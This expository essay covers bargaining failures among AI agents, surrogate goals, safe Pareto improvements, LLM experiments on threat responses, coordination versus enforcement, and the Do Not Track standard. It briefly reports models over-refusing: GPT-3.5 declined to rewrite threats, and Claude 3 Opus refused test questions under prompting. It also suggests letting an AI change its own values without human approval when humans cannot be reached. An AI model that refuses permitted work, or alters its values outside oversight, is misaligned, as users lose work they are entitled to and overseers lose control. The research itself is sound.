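DiGiovanni and colleagues give an example in which reading code does not prevent a clash. Two AI assistants have to agree on a time for their principals to meet. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both principals get 0. Suppose each principal believes that the other's assistant will insist on its favourite slot but give way to a program that never budges. Each principal's best reply is then to submit a program that never budges, so both do, and the meeting never happens.

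The paper calls this miscoordination, but under Hammond and colleagues' definitions it is a conflict, because the principals want different slots. The example also doesn't show that such clashes are inevitable among agents that can make conditional commitments. *Taboo "equilibrium"*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes that claim from the weaker one that each way of avoiding a clash can fail. The center is a London research organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, and its current and former staff have produced much of the work on this subject.

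### Deflecting a threat

Bargains can also fail when one side makes a threat and the other refuses to give in. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of two business rivals, Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she wastes $100 and Bob's business suffers.

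A surrogate goal would change the encounter as follows:

1. Bob picks something that would cost Alice as much as the advertisements but would not hurt him, such as Alice burning $100 of her own money.
2. He makes his agent care about preventing this exactly as much as it cares about preventing the advertisements, and lets Alice verify the change.
3. Alice threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market.
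4. The agent gives in or refuses, with the same probabilities as if she had threatened to run the advertisements.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $300 and be worth $200 to Alice, that the advertisements would cost Bob $500, and that his agent gives in to 60% of such threats. Alice's expected gain is 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100, or $80, whichever threat she makes. Bob's expected loss is 0.6 × 300 + 0.4 × 500, or $380, if she threatens to run advertisements, but only 0.6 × 300, or $180, if she threatens to burn money. The surrogate goal removes only the damage he suffers when his agent refuses, so Alice still wants him out of the market, and he still leaves it 60% of the time.

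Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in, but this would make Alice worse off, so she would have a reason to resist or pre-empt the commitment. He could also pay her to leave him alone, but he would have to estimate how the dispute would otherwise end. Surrogate goals need no such estimate, which Oesterheld and colleagues see as an advantage.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post.

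### What a surrogate goal needs in order to work

Alice must believe that Bob's agent cares about burnt money. If she suspects that it will ignore the threat, she will go back to threatening advertisements. With the figures above, her expected gain from threatening an agent that gives in with probability p is 200p − 100(1 − p), or 300p − 100. If the agent gave in to only 40% of threats to burn money, she would expect to gain $20 from such a threat, compared with $80 from threatening advertisements.

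An agent that responds too strongly to threats against the surrogate goal causes a different problem. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to 30% of ordinary threats, so Alice expects to lose $10 by making one and doesn't threaten him. If the agent gives in to 40% of threats to burn money, she expects to gain $20 by making one of those, and Bob faces a threat that he would have avoided without the surrogate goal.

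Even a perfect match leaves Alice indifferent between the two threats, so she may still choose the harmful one. DiGiovanni's solution is to make the harmless threat slightly cheaper, for example by having the agent respond to a threat to burn $99 as it would to a threat of $100 worth of advertisements. A larger discount could compensate Alice for any remaining doubt about the agent's sincerity. Alternatively, the agent could become a little more resistant to ordinary threats. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this could harm Bob if Alice failed to notice the surrogate goal and made an ordinary threat.

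The surrogate goal must also leave bargaining power unchanged. Bob knows that burnt money won't hurt him, so he may take a harder line, for instance by binding his agent to high demands. Alice would then be worse off and have no reason to accept the substitution. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already dislikes burnt money has something to lose from a clash when it sets its demands, unlike a principal who expects every clash to be harmless.

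### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). They consider principals who delegate a game to representatives and can change the representatives' instructions, either by limiting their actions or by telling them to value outcomes differently. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as if the representatives had played the original game. The principals don't have to predict how the representatives will play.

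In their main example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to claim it, and if both commissions send troops to claim it, the countries fight a devastating war. The countries can instead tell their commissions to send only political leaders, and to treat a clash between the leaders' claims as if it were as bad as war. The commissions face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices, but if both claim the desert, there is no war. Each instruction takes effect only if the other country gives the same one, since otherwise a country could cheat by sending troops against a rival that had sent only leaders.

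This reasoning assumes, first, that representatives never choose an action if another is better whatever the other side does, and that removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, it assumes that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs. A surrogate goal for a single agent is a special case in which one principal changes what its agent values and the other side changes only which threat it makes.

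Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example based on the game of Chicken shows how such a change affects the payoffs. Each player can dare or swerve, and if both dare, the result is a disaster. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but it never does because swerving is always better for it. Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper, reveal them at the same time, and let the slips determine what they do.

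| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs with slips |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", for example, the second concedes and the first pays the second 3, leaving the first with 5 and the second with 3. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery between the original disaster and both swerving, with odds that give an average payoff of −2. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives as before. In both versions there is an equilibrium in which each player dares with probability 1/6, so both dare one time in 36. Both daring does less harm in the new version, but it is just as likely.

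The slips are easier to check than surrogate goals. Anyone can see whether the players did what the slips required, whereas checking a surrogate goal means finding out what an agent cares about. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026) studies commitments that others can verify after the event, and adds contracts with an outside party who gains or loses money depending on the slips. With such contracts, safe Pareto improvements exist in nearly every game in which the players have anything to gain jointly. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies similar reasoning to people who design rules for others, showing how they can sometimes establish that one game is better than another without knowing which equilibrium the players will reach.

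The assumption that agents play equivalent games alike is reasonable for ideal strategists, but language models may violate it. In El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt, groups cooperated more or less often depending on the prompt, even when the payoffs stayed the same. A model may likewise respond differently to a threat to burn money than to an ordinary threat, even if it is instructed to treat the two as equal.

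### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested how closely they could get a model to match those two responses. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money to bake pineapple pizzas. The model could only give in or refuse.

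In early trials, some models refused nearly every threat, which would have made the test trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to ordinary ones. The experimenters therefore wrote prompts that made the responses more varied and discouraged giving in to pointless threats, so the study does not show how often these models would give in without those prompts.

The experimenters tried four methods:

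- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained the model further on examples in which its answers to surrogate threats matched the usual answers to ordinary ones.
- **Scaffolding:** A program called the model three times, with a fresh prompt each time. The model first decided whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, then rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responded to the rewritten version.
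- **Scaffolding with a trained translator:** This worked in the same way, except that the experimenters fine-tuned the model that rewrote the threats.

Scaffolding uses separate prompts so that the model doesn't know, when it responds, that the original threat was harmless. If it knew, it might be less willing to give in.

For each scenario, the experimenters sampled 20 responses to estimate how often the model gave in. For each method, they compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it originally gave in to the ordinary threat, and averaged the squared differences. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points.

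Fine-tuning came closest to a perfect match, with scaffolding close behind and prompting much worse. The gap between prompting and scaffolding is the more reliable finding because it held across several models. Only GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned, and under scaffolding it refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. No single model therefore allows a clean comparison of fine-tuning and scaffolding.

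A surrogate goal should affect only responses to threats. Bob, for example, would not want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. To test this, the experimenters wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which the model could stop money from burning but nobody made a threat. The table shows the approximate change in how often the model acted to save the money.

| Method | Change in percentage points |
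|---|---|
| Scaffolding | At most 1 to 5, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | A little over 5 |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10 |

Scaffolding has the smallest side effects because the model receives the original text unless it has detected a surrogate threat. Scaffolding and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores substantially, apparently because it refused more questions, but did not affect GPT-4's.

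The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may follow the simple prompt better. More importantly, the experiment had no threatener, so it shows that an agent can be built to respond in roughly the right way, but not that a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. With scaffolding, the goal exists only in the program around the model, which the owner could quietly remove, so a threatener would have to verify the whole system.

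Real disputes also allow more than two responses. Bob's agent could answer hostile advertisements with friendly ones, but it has no equivalent response to burnt money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future tests could measure how much other agents extract with each kind of threat.

### Why agents might not adopt these improvements

In an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, DiGiovanni writes that capable AI systems will probably find and use safe Pareto improvements without help, since these make everyone better off, but that this is not certain enough to rely on when a failed bargain could be catastrophic. The center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that would rule out such improvements later, study when agents have reason to adopt the improvements, and prepare AI assistants to take over some of the research.

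Developers could block these improvements by accident. Suppose a company forbids its AI to change its values without human approval, as a sensible precaution against misbehaviour. If the AI faces a threat when it can't reach humans, it can't adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for that case. AI systems could also block these improvements by making hasty commitments.

Agents may also decline to take part because they expect others to demand more once failure is less harmful. Suppose the agents dividing 10 units arrange to get 3 each, instead of nothing, if bargaining fails. An agent that binds itself to 6 now expects 6(1 − q) + 3q, or 6 − 3q. This beats a certain 4 whenever q is below two thirds, rather than only below one third, as before. This gives the agents more reason to make clashing demands, unless they choose their demands as if failure still left them with nothing.

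DiGiovanni considers two ways to define that restraint. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known that the other side would not take part. An agent that asks everyone for 6 satisfies participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have asked for only 5 had it known that the other side would stay out. Researchers have not settled which condition an agent's counterparts would insist on.

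Even agents that all want a safe Pareto improvement may disagree about which one. Two countries might agree to replace a war with a lottery, but the stronger one wants the odds to reflect its chance of winning the war and the weaker one wants a coin toss. If neither gives way, they have no agreement to replace the war.

### Can an agent have its own reasons to adopt one?

DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that, under certain conditions, each agent would choose to take part without any prior agreement. Their argument uses what they call renegotiation programs. In the scheduling example, each assistant still demands its favourite slot, but its program adds a clause for when the demands clash. If the other program has a similar clause that proposes the same alternative, both accept it. With slot 3 as the alternative, each principal gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0, though each would still prefer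 the payoff of 3 from its favourite slot.

If the other program has no such clause, an agent loses nothing by adding one, as long as the other side doesn't punish it for doing so. If the other program has a matching clause, the agent can only gain. To handle clauses that don't match, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program propose a set of alternatives, and the programs then pick from those that both accept. An agent can safely include alternatives that are no better for the other side than if it gave in completely, because the other side then gains nothing by provoking a clash.

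If every agent does this, each is guaranteed at least what it would get from the efficient outcome it likes least. That is 1 in the scheduling example and 0 in the division of 10 units, where one efficient outcome gives everything to the other agent. In the division, the guarantee adds nothing if a failed bargain leaves each agent with 0. If failure also led to a fight that left each agent with −5, the guarantee would raise the worst result to 0, but the agents could still miss out on the 10 units.

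The argument assumes that agents choose their programs independently and can perfectly verify one another's programs, including how those programs would have responded to different ones. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that independence may be unnecessary, though that work still needs checking. The most disputed assumption is that no agent expects others to bargain harder because it has offered a fallback. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) called its assumptions about beliefs mild, but the version revised on 4 July 2026, *Update for readers*, calls them "arguably strong".

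One reason for the change is an objection by the researcher Lukas Finnveden. In the published method, an agent offers the fallback whatever the other side does, so the other side has little to lose by rejecting alternatives it would otherwise have accepted. The proposed fix is to offer the fallback only to agents that don't respond this way. The revised text describes this fix as promising but expresses little confidence that it works, and DiGiovanni's agenda lists it as still needing a formal check. The agenda also raises the possibility that agents will judge one another by crude signs, such as whether they use safe Pareto improvements at all. An agent that stays out might then demand more from every agent that takes part, which would give each of them a reason to stay out too.

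## What if one problem contains both coordination and conflict?

The two scheduling assistants that never agreed on a meeting time faced a distribution problem. In such a problem, all parties prefer any of several agreements to no agreement, but they rank those agreements differently. The Battle of the Sexes is the smallest example. Suppose a northern firm and a southern firm must keep shared records in one data centre, and each firm's agent picks either a northern or a southern centre. If the picks match, the nearer firm gets 3 and the other gets 2. If they differ, the records are useless and both firms get 0.

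Either agreement would hold without policing, like the right-of-way rule at Stein's crossroads. The firms' difficulty is agreeing on one centre in the first place, because each prefers its own.

Giving the agents a message channel doesn't solve this kind of problem. Farrell showed that when agents make announcements simultaneously, each gets an average payoff of less than 2. Letting only one agent speak favours its firm, so the firms would have to agree on which agent speaks.

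Fining both agents whenever their picks differ doesn't settle the dispute either. With a fine of 5, matching on either centre is still an equilibrium. If the agents choose at random in equilibrium, each now picks its favourite with probability 8/15 instead of 3/5, and they match just under 50% of the time, up from 48%. No fine of this kind, however large, can raise that rate above one half, and a fine of 5 lowers each agent's average payoff from 1.2 to about −1.3. A fine of more than 3 for using the southern centre would make both agents choose the northern one, but the enforcer would be deciding the dispute in the northern firm's favour.

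### What can choose between two agreements

A coin flip that both agents can see would resolve this. If both follow the result, each has an expected payoff of 2.5, and neither gains by ignoring it while the other obeys. Taking turns yields the same average over time, as long as the firms deal with each other often enough and can agree on who goes first.

A side payment removes the element of chance. The agents use the northern centre, and the northern firm pays the southern one 0.5, which leaves each with 2.5. But any payment from 0 to 1.8 leaves both firms with at least the 1.2 they would average by choosing at random, so they may now argue about the amount.

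The firms could also adopt a fairness rule, such as maximising the total payoff or helping whoever would get less. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) defines a rule as impartial if swapping the players' places would not change its verdict. The paper notes that a fair coin toss can satisfy every impartial rule in a symmetric game like this one.

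People who play the game repeatedly tend to take turns. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite option even when paired with a simple partner that alternated. The textbook survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still cites this result. Slightly newer models varied widely in *FAIRGAME* (2025). By the end of the repeated games, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to. That measure counts a match on either option as a success, so it doesn't distinguish agents that shared the better payoff from pairs in which one agent always gave way. Messages between agents don't remove the variation, since their effect in *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) depended on both the model and the language.

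### Bargaining first, enforcement afterwards

The data-centre dispute ends once the firms pick a centre, but under most agreements the parties are still tempted to cheat. James Fearon objected to Stein and Snidal's distinction for this reason. In *Bargaining, Enforcement and International Cooperation*, he argued that classifying a problem as either coordination or enforcement misdescribes what states face. There are nearly always many ways to write a treaty on arms, trade or pollution, and the parties rank them differently, so they must first bargain over terms and then hold each other to them. Only a few agreements, such as guidelines for air traffic control, largely enforce themselves.

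Fearon also thought that payoff tables with two actions per player had misled scholars. These tables don't show that real bargaining takes time, involves offers and counteroffers, and gives each side a reason to hide the least it would accept. Scholars had used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to model negotiation, although it describes only how parties uphold a deal they have already chosen.

Stein uses the SALT talks as an example of a problem that needs verification. According to Fearon, though, satellites had made it possible to check compliance, so the main obstacles to the 1972 agreement were its terms, especially which missiles would count and at what levels.

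His model combines the two stages. An exporting country and an importing country choose between two trade deals, one in which the importer lowers a barrier and one in which it doesn't. Each holds out for its preferred deal until one gives way, and both lose the benefits of an agreement while they wait. They then play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. A country that cheats gains until the other detects it, after which both defect forever.

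Suppose the deal is worth z a year to a country, cheating is worth a, and mutual defection costs it c. If the country discounts the future at rate r and detection takes D years, it keeps the deal when

z ≥ a − (a + c)e^(−rD).

With a = 2, c = 0.2 and a discount rate of 10%, a country that gets 0.5 a year from the deal will keep it if detection takes less than about 3.8 years. A country that gets only 0.1 a year will keep it only if detection takes less than about 1.5 years. At a discount rate of 5%, both limits roughly double. Deals are therefore easier to enforce when countries are patient. Lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the country that gets less has more reason to cheat.

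Patience has the opposite effect on the bargaining. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 1 more per year than the worse one, and each country loses 5 a year while it waits. At a discount rate of 10%, getting that extra 1 a year forever is worth 10 today. A country will keep waiting only if the rate at which the other gives way, times 10, makes up for the 5 a year it loses, so that rate must be 0.5 a year. The same holds for both countries, so their combined rate is 1 a year and the average delay is one year.

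| Discount rate | Value today of winning the dispute | Average delay | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 6 months | 86% |
| 10% | 10 | 1 year | 63% |
| 5% | 20 | 2 years | 39% |
| 1% | 100 | 10 years | 10% |

The table describes the most wasteful equilibrium. In other equilibria, one country may concede at once. In this example, the countries waste one eleventh of cooperation's discounted value at every discount rate, even when delays are longer, because countries that wait longer also mind waiting less. The extra years matter more to outsiders who suffer in the meantime, such as people living under an arms race.

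The result depends on there being only two possible deals. If the countries can offer any compromise and know each other's costs, bargaining models typically predict immediate agreement. Delay can still occur when costs are private, because a country can hold out to prove that its costs are low. In Fearon's version of this case, each country's annual cost of waiting is between 1 and 2. At a discount rate of 10%, a country with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about 4 years and one with a cost of 1.1 for 17.

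The historical evidence is consistent with the model but tests it only weakly. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, negotiators made the key concessions in May 1967, just before the US government's negotiating authority expired. Border disputes, where a settlement should last indefinitely, can go on for decades, while central banks agree quickly on brief interventions in currency markets. But Fearon could not measure how much governments discounted the future, and he called his assessment preliminary. He also noted that states rarely negotiate seriously over deals they cannot enforce, which biases studies of negotiations toward finding that bargaining is the main obstacle. Snidal had considered the same effect of a long future and expected that the stability of coordination would usually outweigh it.

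Agents that expect to meet again would face both effects. Repetition raised cooperation in CoopEval, but most of its games had one obvious cooperative outcome, so the agents had little reason to hold out for a different one.

### When information and power enter the bargain

When parties don't know which option is better, they have to share what they know while competing over terms. James Morrow concluded in *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* (1994) that these tasks interfere with each other, and that an arrangement can deal with one but not both.

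The data centre example shows why. Suppose one centre might be unreliable, and each agent has some evidence about which. If neither firm preferred one centre, the agents could pool their evidence honestly and choose the more reliable one. But the northern agent gains if the southern centre looks bad, so the southern agent has reason to doubt the northern agent's warnings. Letting the northern agent decide alone would end the dispute over location, but the southern agent might then withhold evidence that favours the northern centre, and the northern agent would have to decide without it. In Morrow's model, the follower withholds information like this because the leader could use it to the follower's disadvantage.

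Such a leader need not be benevolent. Stephen Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power*, argued that power decided most international disputes over communications. States arguing about radio, telephone and satellite rules were mostly choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, where one side's gain was the other's loss. A well-designed institution can make everyone better off only when the outcome lies below that frontier.

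Krasner's cases differ in how much the parties' preferences clashed. Until the 1970s, allocating radio frequencies caused little conflict because states mainly wanted to avoid interference. New technologies then gave more states an interest in particular allocations, and conflict grew. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing the earth from satellites), stronger states could do as they pleased and no common rules emerged. Krasner accepted that institutions were useful, since every party would have been worse off without rules for frequencies, but he argued that bargaining power explains which rules the parties got.

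Fearon's version with private costs gives one reason why. The party that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer, so it tends to get its preferred deal. The economists Farrell and Simcoe describe the same contest in committees that set technical standards. Firms with a stake in one technology argue or stall until somebody concedes, though engineers may hope to search together for the best design. In their model, this process can select the better technology, since its sponsor may hold out longer, but it causes delay.

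### Do the two categories survive?

A defender of the distinction can accept nearly all of this. Fearon's model treats bargaining and enforcement as separate stages, and each responds to different measures. Satellites made arms agreements easier to verify but did not settle how many missiles each side would keep. A deadline can end a dispute over terms but gives nobody a reason to comply later. Morrow also separated the types, classing monitoring and punishment as problems of collaboration, and distribution and information as problems of coordination, in line with Stein.

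This reply defends the categories convincingly, but it changes how a designer should use them. The designer should classify each obstacle within a problem, since one problem may contain several. The designer also can't fix each obstacle in isolation, because a remedy for one can affect another. Making an agreement last longer strengthens enforcement but also raises the stakes in the bargaining. Choosing more equal terms can make enforcement easier, as the detection limits above show.

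Some of Fearon's suggestions for international institutions target the bargaining itself. Institutions can build precedents that make one settlement stand out, set who makes offers and in what order, and make walking away more politically damaging. When there are more than two parties, the others can also threaten to make a deal without a holdout. A platform that hosts AI agents could likewise influence bargaining by setting a default split or a deadline, without adding a message channel or punishing cheating.

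### Turning conflict into coordination

A designer can sometimes change the problem instead of choosing a remedy for it. Scott Barrett (2016) used simple game models in *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* to argue that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily or enforce agreements, but coordinate relatively easily. Where possible, treaties should therefore contain rules that each state wants to follow once enough others do.

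In slides for a talk, Barrett complained that climate negotiators had repeatedly relied on voluntary contributions, and named the Montreal Protocol as the best climate agreement so far. The 1987 treaty phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, many of which also warm the climate. It restricts trade in these chemicals between members and non-members, so as more countries joined, those that stayed out had fewer countries to trade with freely.

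The same device could work among AI agents. Suppose ten companies' agents overload a shared booking service. A company that limits its agents' requests loses 4 but makes the service faster, which is worth 1 to each of the ten. It therefore loses a net 3 by limiting requests, whatever the others do, but if all ten did so, each would gain 6. The companies' agents also do other business with one another, and each pair's business is worth 1 to each side.

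Companies can now join a pact whose members limit their requests and do other business only with members. If k others have joined, a company that stays out gets k from the faster service and 9 − k from its remaining business, which always adds up to 9. A company that joins gets k + 1 from the service, pays 4 and earns k from business with members, for a total of 2k − 3.

| Other companies that have joined | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
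|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 |
| 9 | 15 | 9 |

Once seven others have joined, a company does better by joining too, so nobody has to fine companies that stay out. But "nobody joins" is also an equilibrium, so the companies now have a reassurance problem, as in the Stag Hunt. A clause that delays the pact until eight companies have signed would help, because the pact would then bind no company before joining was worthwhile.

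The device still needs some enforcement. Somebody has to check that members limit their requests, and a member gives up 1 when it turns an outsider away, so it may be tempted to deal in secret. The device works better when compliance is easy to see. For example, treaty rules began in the 1970s to require separate ballast tanks on oil tankers, and port inspectors can check for these tanks more easily than they can catch a tanker discharging oily water at sea.

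*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) describes the result of a link to trade as "at best" a coordination game. If staying out meant losing less business, it would still be the better choice. For instance, if business between each pair were worth only 0.3, a company joining nine others would get 10 − 4 + 2.7 = 8.7, while one staying out would get 9.

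The threshold can also be natural. If countries knew exactly how much warming would trigger a catastrophe, each would have reason to cut emissions once enough others did. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* recounts Barrett and Dannenberg's finding that uncertainty about the threshold turns the game back into a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that people then rarely cooperate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* combines their laboratory results with its own and suggests that the uncertainty may have to shrink to between 30% and 10% of the threshold's value before it prompts collective action. The drafters of a pact can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the number of signatures it needs, but the companies may still be unsure how much the others value one another's business.

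### When agents hold different ideas of fairness

A fairness rule can settle a dispute over terms only if both sides use the same one. Stastny and colleagues show that different rules can easily recommend different outcomes in an asymmetric game. In their version, the northern centre would give the northern firm 4 and the southern firm 1, while the southern centre would give each firm 2.

| Fairness rule | Choice it recommends | Payoffs to the northern and southern firms |
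|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | Northern centre | 4, 1 |
| Help whoever gets less | Southern centre | 2, 2 |
| Maximise the two payoffs multiplied together | A fair coin that both see | 3, 1.5 on average |

All three rules are impartial, and philosophers or economists have defended each one. Yet an agent that maximises the total and one that helps whoever gets less will choose different centres every time, and both firms will get 0. This can happen even if neither agent is selfish and both know all the payoffs. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) makes the same point about more elaborate bargaining rules, noting that what one agent considers fair, another may see as exploitation.

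Well before today's language-model agents, Stastny and colleagues trained small learning programs and then paired programs that had not trained together. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which has one obvious form of cooperation, the pairs usually cooperated. In the uneven games, pairs with the same fairness rule did somewhat worse, and pairs with different rules did much worse.

In one of these games, a red and a blue player moved around a grid collecting coins. They had to collect some coins together, which benefited one player more than the other, but each could collect certain others alone. The players achieved the highest total by always collecting the joint coins. A rule that also took equality into account let the disadvantaged player take a coin alone now and then. Some programs treated this as cheating and punished it, so a disagreement about fairness led to retaliation.

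The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable fairness rules. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different rule, it picked again from its own set instead of punishing the partner. Coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no rule in common.

A stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If the northern agent accepts either centre and the southern one insists on its own, the northern firm gets 2 instead of 4. If both agents are flexible and end up at each centre half the time, the northern firm averages 3 and the southern firm 1.5. Each firm would then do better by making its own agent stubborn, as long as the other stayed flexible, but if both do so, both get 0. The distribution problem has therefore moved from choosing a centre to choosing how flexible to make each agent.

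Studies of language models have come close to repeating this experiment. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), two agents, each told to follow a particular ethical framework, negotiated over how to allocate resources. The outcome emerged from their negotiation, and neither agent simply imposed its framework. The agents also followed their own frameworks inconsistently. On one measure of its allocations, an agent scored 5.17 when told to be utilitarian and 5.54 when told to give priority to the worst-off. Two agents with the same written fairness rule might therefore still disagree, and two with different rules might clash less than the rules suggest.

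Language models seem less prone to deadlock than the earlier programs. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, whereas programs built to maximise their gains often refused them. Across 160 buying and selling tasks in *From Chats to Markets* (2026), models agreed easily but struggled to reach efficient or fair deals. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, a deal that leaves a joint gain unclaimed still counts as conflict, even if both agents accept it readily.

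The terms agents agree to may also have little to do with any fairness rule. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), models bargained over several issues at once. They accurately worked out what their partners wanted but did not reliably use it to get better deals. Opening offers influenced the final agreements more than the agents' preferences did. Requiring an agent to name what it wanted in return for each concession made individual offers look more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. A firm that learns this can have its agent open with an extreme offer, and if its partner does the same, the agents may no longer agree as readily as these models have.

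## What happens when a standard is written to settle a clash of interests?

Agents can make extreme opening offers in any message format. If a standard required every offer to list its terms in the same order, each agent would read the other's demands correctly, but neither would have a reason to demand less. Such a standard governs how agents express a wish or an offer, but whether anyone honours that wish or offer depends on what they gain or lose by doing so.

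When each robot at the loading bay gains by rushing, a standard "please queue" message achieves nothing without a penalty for ignoring it. A message format can make refusals easier to detect, but detecting them doesn't help if nobody punishes them.

Parties that expect to lose from a standard can also join the committee that drafts it and argue for weaker obligations. The parties then fight over the wording, much as the states Krasner describes fought over which radio rules to adopt. Two web standards illustrate these problems.

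### Do Not Track

Advertising companies follow people from one website to another to learn what might interest them. Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people object. A browser with the setting on added the line "DNT: 1" to each request it sent to a website. A value of 0 meant the person accepted tracking, and leaving the line out meant they had expressed no preference.

The idea dates from 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates privacy in the United States, soon backed it. According to a history from the University of Oxford (2020), the commission saw it as an alternative to failed self-regulation by the industry, whose own cookie-based opt-out system was unreliable. In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, began work on a common standard. By 2012 all major browsers had implemented the signal.

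Getting websites to act on it was harder. W3C closed its working group on 17 January 2019, with a notice explaining that adoption had not proceeded (Jia, 2019). W3C's Wendy Seltzer had suggested saying more bluntly that too few sites were willing to adopt the specification and that browser makers had stopped developing it, according to an email from O'Neill, who took part in the group.

The final specification, W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019), required little of websites. It warns that "merely expressing a preference does not imply that all recipients will comply" and sets no rules for what compliance involves. A site could publish its tracking status at a fixed address, link to an outside audit and name a set of rules it claimed to follow. W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019) offered one such set. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik points out that sites faced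 no punishment for ignoring the signal. Twitter honoured it at first and later stopped.

### Why so few sites honoured it

The simplest explanation is that honouring the signal cost money. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, made this argument to explain why its own website refused the signal. ITIF (2012) expected little harm if only a few people used Do Not Track but a substantial loss of revenue if many did. Suppose a site earns an extra $3 per thousand page views by targeting its advertisements. If it honours the signal, it loses $30 per million views when one visitor in a hundred sends it, and $1,500 when half do. Sites therefore had more reason to refuse the signal as it became more popular.

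In 2012 Microsoft announced that its browser would send the signal by default. Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, suggest that this may have ended an already stagnant process. The default raised the cost of compliance and gave sites reason to doubt that a signal reflected anyone's choice. W3C's final specification rules out such defaults for ordinary browsers because recipients needed to believe that the user had deliberately chosen the setting.

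Another explanation is that nobody had settled what the signal meant. Boing Boing (2018) reports that Reddit said it took no action because there was no accepted standard for how websites should respond. Tene and Hughes, who interviewed participants, found that the group had not defined "tracking" after more than two years. The trade publication ClickZ counted more than 100 group teleconferences that had not produced a definition. If vagueness was the main obstacle, Do Not Track was largely a case of miscoordination, and clearer wording should have helped.

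The vagueness arose because the definition of "tracking" would decide who lost money, so agreeing on one meant settling the original dispute. *The Trouble with ID Cookies* (Narayanan, 2012) described two rival proposals with very different practical consequences, one backed chiefly by the advertising industry and the other by privacy advocates. By the end of 2013, according to Boing Boing, the group was discussing a version that would let companies collect people's data but not use it to target advertisements at them.

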